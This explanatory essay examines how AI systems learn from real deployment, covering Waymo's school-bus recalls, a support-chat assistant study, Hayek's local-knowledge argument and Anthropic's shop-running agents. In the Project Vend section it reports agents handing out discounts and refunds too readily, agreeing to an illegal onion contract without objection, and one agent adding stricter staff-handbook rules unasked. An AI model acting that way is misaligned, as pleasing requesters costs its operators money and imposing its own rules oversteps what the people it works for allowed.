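One of these later cases had a different cause, a remote worker's mistake. On 12 January a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The November fix had stopped cars from putting a bus's progress ahead of the duty to wait, but it couldn't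 prevent this kind of error.

Five other vehicles, apparently driven by people, passed the same bus. Each of those drivers would have to learn the lesson separately, whereas Waymo could correct its whole fleet once it had found the cause. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that Waymo had already met with the school district in December to review data on buses' light patterns. They also report that the company is confident its cars do better around school buses than people do, but they give no figures to support this.

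In November 2026 the regulator began examining whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after every car received it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher, asks when a company should stop operating if it knows its software is breaking road rules. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he recounts that Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo refused. Waymo could easily have paused its cars, since it controls all of them.

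Waymo restricted its fleet in two later recalls. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. By 20 April, Waymo had updated the maps and tightened the weather limits for every affected car, but was still developing a full repair (NHTSA). In the other recall, cars could enter closed freeway construction zones and continue at speed, so Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had a repair (NHTSA).

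Central control lets Waymo withdraw its cars during floods if they drive badly in them. Authorities can close a flooded road, but they can't withdraw only the people who drive badly in floods. But Waymo's cars can also fail together. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked other vehicles.

### The argument over a speed limit

Faults like these bear on a wider dispute about how quickly AI systems can learn practical work. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. Narayanan debated this claim with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025).

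Narayanan argues that a driving system or a travel-booking agent has to encounter failures in real conditions to learn from them. Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. He thinks a system can learn to handle unusual cases without engineers always having to write a rule for each one, but he expects it will often have to learn inside real organisations, on real tasks.

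He treats the harm from errors as a separate obstacle. An AI tool that writes a poor research report wastes the reader's time, while an agent that shops for someone can spend their money on the wrong thing. Driving is an extreme case because mistakes in the physical world can't be undone, as a Waymo executive points out in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

Cotra replies that skills might transfer from games, code and simulations, where systems can easily make many attempts. She says AI companies hope that ten million attempts at video games will reduce the real examples needed to learn a job such as law from ten million to 10,000, and she thinks they could succeed. She also thinks a system that can notice its own mistakes and learn from few examples might become reliable without a huge collection of real failures.

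Learning from fewer examples would greatly shorten the time a fleet needs to learn to handle a rare driving situation. If a situation arises once every *m* miles, a fleet that drives *v* miles a week needs about *nm*/*v* weeks to meet it *n* times. Suppose *m* is 10 million and *v* is 4 million. The fleet would need about 480 years to collect 10,000 examples, but only 25 weeks to collect ten. Reducing the number of examples by a factor of 1,000 shortens the wait as much as making the fleet 1,000 times larger.

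Narayanan agreed that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or truly convincing simulations, would count against his view. He said the most persuasive experiment would be to develop a real-world skill, such as self-driving, entirely or mostly in a laboratory.

### What the driving record supports

Waymo has partly carried out that experiment. By early 2026 its system had done most of its practice in simulation, driving billions of miles there and nearly 200 million on the road. The simulator it announced in February is adapted from Genie 3, a general Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied set of videos. It can produce scenes the fleet has never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. Waymo also uses a model trained with Google's Gemini to interpret unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand.

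This is the kind of transfer Cotra had in mind. But Waymo has not reported how well its cars would drive without these general models, so the size of their contribution is unknown.

There is better evidence that driving skill transfers between cities. In Austin and Atlanta, where the fleet has driven least, its cars had about 7 airbag crashes. At the human rate, they would have had about 73. The fleet could hardly have done so well if it had needed to learn from scratch in each city.

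Waabi, another self-driving company, reports a 99.7% realism score for its simulator, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). The score comes from the company's own test of whether its vehicle drives the same way in simulation and in reality. A high score is evidence that the simulator reproduces the tested situations well, but not that it includes situations nobody thought to test. Raquel Urtasun, Waabi's founder, thinks companies should have to prove that their simulators are realistic.

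The recalls support Narayanan, because Waymo's tests missed the school-bus fault and it reached every car before anyone noticed. Waymo insists in both of its accounts that nothing can replace real driverless miles. Even driving with a human supervisor can miss problems, because the supervisor may compensate for them without realising it. Waymo has a commercial reason to emphasise road experience, since its competitors have less of it, but the recalls support its claim.

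The 17 years since Waymo's project began in 2009 are weaker evidence of a limit on how fast centralised learning can progress. The project predates modern deep learning, and a company starting now could begin with much better models. Waymo announced one million miles in 2023 and had passed 271 million less than three and a half years later.

Real roads therefore still seem necessary for finding faults, though simulation probably reduces how many real examples Waymo needs of each fault it finds. That fits a moderate version of Narayanan's argument, but it doesn't show that learning from deployment must be slow, especially for a company that can keep adding cars.

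Many other jobs may be harder to simulate. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that most written material about work contains descriptions and advice, but no record of the steps people took. Better sample efficiency can't help if that data doesn't exist. He also doubts that a simulator could supply the data where success depends on the preferences of customers or rivals, which nobody knows until those customers or rivals act. He calls part of this argument a guess.

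Driving is an easier case on both counts, because Waymo has detailed recordings and the physics of cars is well understood. If driving still needs real experience, work that depends on customers and rivals probably does too. But Waymo's system is built for one task and learns mainly between releases, so the driving record is only weak evidence about the more general systems in Cotra's argument, which could work out unfamiliar situations as they met them. The best models had begun to do this in new games by late 2026.

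## Work inside firms: shared practice and local knowledge

Most office work has neither a proof checker nor a good simulator, but companies often record what their workers do. In customer support, the record includes every message and usually whether the worker solved the problem. Support workers themselves learn much as drivers do, from their own cases and a little coaching. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied what happened when a large software company gave its support workers an assistant trained on past conversations.

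### An assistant trained on other people's chats

The study covers 5,172 workers and about 3 million chats. Most of the workers were in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small businesses in the United States. A chat took about 40 minutes, mostly spent finding out what was wrong.

The assistant's developers started with OpenAI's GPT-3 and trained it further on past chats, labelled with results such as whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took. They gave extra weight to chats by the best workers. The assistant suggests replies and links to technical documents, which workers can use, edit or ignore. On average, workers followed 38% of its suggestions. It suggests nothing on topics where it has too little training data.

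The company introduced the assistant in stages, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. Only two people ran the training sessions, and managers avoided sending a whole team at once, so members of the same team often started in different months. This let the researchers compare workers who had just received the assistant with those still waiting. For example, if workers with the assistant went from 2.0 to 2.5 solved problems an hour while those still waiting went from 2.0 to 2.2, the estimated effect would be 0.3 problems an hour.

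The actual estimate was also a gain of 0.30 problems an hour, or 15% of the earlier average of 1.97. Simply comparing workers who had the assistant with those who never received it would have exaggerated the gain. The first group solved 2.5 problems an hour and the second solved 1.7, but the first group had already been solving 2.0 before it got the assistant.

| Workers | Problems solved per hour | Quality of the chats |
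|---|---|---|
| All | +15% | no significant change |
| Least skilled fifth | +36% | improved |
| Most skilled fifth | no significant change | slightly worse |

The assistant also helped new workers learn the job faster. Those who had it performed as well after two months as those without it did after more than six.

Managers decided who received the assistant first, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. A small pilot with random assignment gave similar results, but the researchers had no records of its control group, so they compared the pilot's users with everyone else.

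*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba. Using an AI assistant made support workers in the lowest of five groups respond about 12% faster, but made those in the highest group respond about 9% more slowly. Customers of the highest group also became 3.5 percentage points more likely to return with the same problem.

### How tacit knowledge spread

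The best support workers ask more questions before they offer a solution, so they avoid solving the wrong problem. They would find it hard to write down when to stop asking, or how to calm an angry customer. The assistant could learn some of this from their chats without anyone having to put it into words.

After the assistant arrived, the messages of less skilled workers became more like those of skilled ones. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between the two groups rose from 0.55 to 0.61. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, because customers' questions may have changed too.

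Software failures made it possible to test whether workers had learned anything themselves. When the assistant stopped working, workers who had been using it still finished chats faster than before they received it. The gain was small if the failure came after one month of use and larger after three. Workers who had mostly ignored its suggestions showed no gain.

This is fairly good evidence that some of the knowledge had passed from the model to the people, though the size of the effect is uncertain. When the assistant failed, chats were 15% to 25% shorter than before it was introduced, compared with 10% to 15% shorter when it was working. People are unlikely to do better without the assistant, so the difference probably reflects the small number of failures or the kinds of question people asked during them.

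The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, where it shortened chats by 14%. The reduction was about 10% for the most common topics and 11% for the rarest. Even new workers know how to reset a password, and the model has few examples of very rare problems. A moderately rare question, such as how to deduct child support from someone's wages, may be new to one worker even though others at the company have dealt with it often.

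### Who finds the next good answer

The assistant can only pass on good answers that someone has already found. If an update to the company's software causes an unfamiliar fault, past chats contain no solution, so a support worker or engineer has to find one before the model can learn it.

The people best able to do this may have less reason to try once an adequate suggestion is on the screen. The most skilled workers increased their use of the suggestions as quickly as everyone else, although the quality of their chats fell slightly. Those chats then became training data for later versions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign that the assistant got worse during the study, since workers who started later, with a more recent version, gained as much in their first month as earlier ones had. But the problem would be least likely to appear in a study like this one, which covered a fairly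 stable product over a limited period.

Pay could make it worse. Managers estimated that bonuses for targets such as speed and solved problems made up 20% to 40% of a worker's income. A worker who spends two hours finding a solution that thousands of others will use looks slow and may earn less. The researchers suggest that companies might need to pay workers for what they contribute to the model's training.

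### Hayek's argument about local knowledge

A support chat leaves a complete written record, but much of the knowledge people use at work does not. This was the central point of Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. The economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy efficiently. Hayek replied that nobody could give the board that information.

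Hayek had in mind facts about particular times and places, such as which lorry will return half empty or which surplus stock could fill a gap in supplies. Such facts may matter for only a day. Galiani's *AI at Your Side* describes the knowledge in Hayek's argument as fragmented, local, often tacit and constantly changing. Hayek concluded that the people who have this knowledge should make the decisions, and that prices can coordinate those decisions. For example, a builder will use less copper when its price rises, without having to know which mine has closed.

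In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that AI weakens both obstacles a planner faced. It can turn more local knowledge into records that a company can copy, as the support assistant did, and it lets a headquarters process far more of these records. A shopkeeper once knew better than a distant executive which ice cream regular customers liked, but an executive with detailed sales data may now know at least as well.

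They set out the argument in a model with two managers, each running one shop, and a headquarters, and ask who should own the shops. Ownership matters because contracts can't specify every useful effort. A manager who owns the shop has a stronger reason to study the neighbourhood's tastes, because they could still profit from that knowledge if the deal with headquarters fell through.

Let *v* be the extra value created when a manager makes a little more effort while working with headquarters and one shop. Let λ be the factor by which coordinating both shops raises that value, and α the share of it that the manager could get alone. Leaving out a term that is the same in both cases, the manager's incentive to make the effort is

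λ*v*/6 if headquarters owns the shops, and *v*/6 + α*v*/2 if the managers own them

The fractions come from a standard rule for dividing profits, the Shapley value, which depends on what each person adds to the possible partnerships. Headquarters also has at least as strong an incentive when it owns the shops. Central ownership is therefore certain to create more value if

λ > 1 + 3α

If a manager could get a fifth of the value alone, for example, coordination would have to raise it by more than 60%.

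All this assumes that headquarters can obtain the managers' knowledge. If it can't, a second shop is useless to headquarters without the second manager, so λ disappears from the manager's incentive under central ownership. That incentive is then *v*/6, which is less than the *v*/6 + α*v*/2 under manager ownership, so the managers should own the shops, as Hayek concluded.

Processing capacity matters too. If there are *N* shops and headquarters can coordinate only *K* of them, the condition becomes

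λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 shops and α at one fifth, λ must exceed about 6 if headquarters can handle 20 shops, but only about 1.2 if it can handle all 100.

The model predicts the direction of AI's effect but not its size, because nobody has measured λ or α for a real company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support the model with examples such as Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain whose headquarters used software in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. They also point out that the four largest US retailers had less than 15% of the market in the 1970s and now have over 40%. This growth in market share is weak support, since large chains can also grow by buying goods at lower prices.

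The support assistant spread the best workers' knowledge to everyone else without moving decisions to the centre. Each worker still chose what to tell the customer. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this in their model, where local control may become more practical if headquarters can pass its own knowledge to the shops.

### Reasons to doubt the reply

People may not want to share what they know. A shop manager's knowledge gives them income and bargaining power as long as headquarters depends on it. Once the company can record and copy that knowledge, the manager has less reason to learn more and some reason to keep the most valuable parts private. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that central control can weaken people's incentives to develop their skills. A support worker who fears that the assistant will let the company hire cheaper novices is in a similar position, although the study of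 the assistant had no data on wages or hiring.

Some knowledge also doesn't exist until someone acts. In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* (Project Syndicate; also published by Addis Fortune, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu emphasises that Hayek was concerned with how people create information as they adapt to change, as well as how they use it. The essay quotes Hayek's remark that such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics". Nobody knows how many customers will buy a new kind of bread at a certain price until a bakery offers it. *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* (Knowledge Problem) likewise describes economic outcomes as a consequence of people's choices and actions.

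This objection is strong against a planner who only collects statistics, but weaker against a company that experiments. A chain with 1,000 shops could try the new bread in 50 of them, compare sales with those of similar shops and send the result to the rest within a week. Independent bakers would learn more slowly from each other. But the chain tests only ideas that come from its headquarters or software, and a thousand independent bakers will try some that nobody at headquarters would have considered.

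Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect local decisions to keep an advantage where people notice things machines don't, where cases are rare, and where conditions change fast. They think these exceptions will shrink as AI improves.

### Managers who overrule algorithms

If local managers have useful information that a central tool lacks, they should improve its decisions when they overrule it. Many companies let managers do this. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues describe how algorithms set the prices of most products at the online retailer Zalando, while managers monitor the prices and can change them.

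*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied managers who hired for low-skilled service jobs at 15 companies. The companies introduced a job test that recommended some applicants over others, but managers could ignore its recommendations. The test reached 131 locations at different times, so the researchers could compare locations that had it with those that did not have it yet. According to ERE's *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*, the data covered 300,000 hires.

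In an earlier version of the paper, Hoffman and colleagues estimated that the test increased the time new workers stayed in the job by about 15%. They also found that, among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who overruled the test more often made worse hires on average. If managers had mainly been using good private information, those who overruled it more often should have made better hires. The researchers concluded that managers often overrule the test because of bias or mistakes.

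The result is about managers who overrule often, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. Managers decided for themselves how often to overrule, so those who did so more often may have differed in other ways. How long someone stays is also an incomplete measure of a good hire, since a manager might prefer an excellent worker who will leave after six months.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested how profits changed at a car parts retailer when its merchants could overrule its software. Overruling lowered profits overall but raised them for products whose sales were still growing. For established and declining products, the company did better to follow the software.

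The merchants do well with products whose sales are growing because these products have short sales histories, which make the software's estimates unreliable. A merchant may also know that a certain car has become popular locally and that its owners will soon need brake pads. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the software has plenty of data, and the merchant's hunch is more likely to make the decision worse.

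Suppose the software's sales forecast is typically off by 10% for old products and 40% for new ones, while a merchant's is off by 25% for both. The merchant should then decide about new products and leave old ones to the software. If most products are old, a merchant who always overrules the software will lose money on average, despite forecasting new products better.

Hiring is more like the case of the old products. The test applies the same scoring to very many applicants, while a manager meets each one briefly. The manager also gets poor feedback. It may take months to find out whether a new worker will stay, and nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have done, so years of experience can make a manager more confident without making their judgements much more accurate.

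The two studies therefore give Hayek limited support. Local knowledge improved decisions where the central tool had little data, but giving local people the final say everywhere made results worse. A company could let merchants overrule the software on new products, then record their reasons and the results to improve the software.

### AI agents that run shops

An AI agent that runs a shop can gather local knowledge itself, as a human manager would, because it deals with the same customers and suppliers every day. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. People stocked the shelves, while the agent chose the products, set the prices and answered customers.

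Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop run by an AI agent. The shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once, so the designers gave the agent a tool for keeping notes. The agent gave discount codes to almost anyone who asked, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. When an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense if 99% of the customers were staff, the agent agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. *Project Vend* reports that the agent "did not reliably learn from these mistakes" and that the shop lost money.

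An agent that has somewhere to write lessons down must therefore still record the right lesson, find it again when it matters and act on it. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training to be helpful made it too willing to agree to customers' requests. If so, a note would have had to outweigh that tendency every time someone asked for a discount.

A second trial went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, describes shops in San Francisco, New York and London that by then rarely had a loss-making week. The agent ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It had a database of customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic considers this last requirement one of the most effective changes, and compares such checklists to an organisation's memory.

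People did most of the learning here. They noticed that the agent was selling at a loss, worked out why and changed its instructions and tools. The trial can't show how much each change helped, because Anthropic made several at once and staff were also growing tired of asking for discounts.

Anthropic also added a second AI agent as the shop agent's boss. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the boss tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents used the same underlying model and shared many of its weaknesses. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids, neither agent objected, and another employee had to tell them it was illegal.

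In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to full-sized businesses. In its shops and cafés, a lead agent makes the decisions and passes tasks such as purchasing to other agents, while human employees do the physical work (Fortune, 2026). At a café in Stockholm, the agent ordered 120 eggs although the kitchen had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones, according to *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). The staff had the kind of knowledge Hayek described, but the agent got it only when they spoke up.

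Agents show some signs of retaining lessons. RetailWire reports that the agent at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, saw an employee using a phone during a quiet hour and added stricter rules to the staff handbook. It also gave a customer a free sweatshirt in return for a promised video, but later refused when a reporter tried to get a candle the same way. It may have learned to be more careful, or it may simply have answered differently the second time.

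A better test would be to run two similar shops with the same model and instructions, and erase the agent's notes in one of them every night. If the other shop's profits improved faster, the notes would be the likely reason. Tablan compared agents with and without such a memory on other tasks, and the agents with a memory improved, but the published accounts of the shops include no such comparison.

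### Notes, instructions and weights

Reports that an agent "learned" something can refer to three different places where people or software store the lesson.

| Where the lesson is | Who can use it | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's notes | That agent | The agent finds and follows the note |
| Shared instructions and tools | Every agent that receives them | Someone decides that the lesson applies to all of them |
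| The model's weights | Every copy of the new version | Developers collect examples, train the model and release it |

The staff handbook at Andon Market belongs in the first row until someone sends it to another shop. Most of the improvement Anthropic describes came from the second row and from switching to newer general models. By December 2025, Anthropic had not trained a model specifically to run shops and had mentioned this only as a longer-term possibility. Cursor's frequent retraining on users' responses belongs in the third row, and it depends on a huge number of similar attempts with a clear sign of success. A shop that makes a few unusual purchases each week provides much less to train on.

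Sharing everything would also be a mistake. The fact that the Stockholm café has no stove is useful to the agent running it but would mislead an agent running a café with a full kitchen. An instruction to check a kitchen's equipment before ordering ingredients would help both agents.
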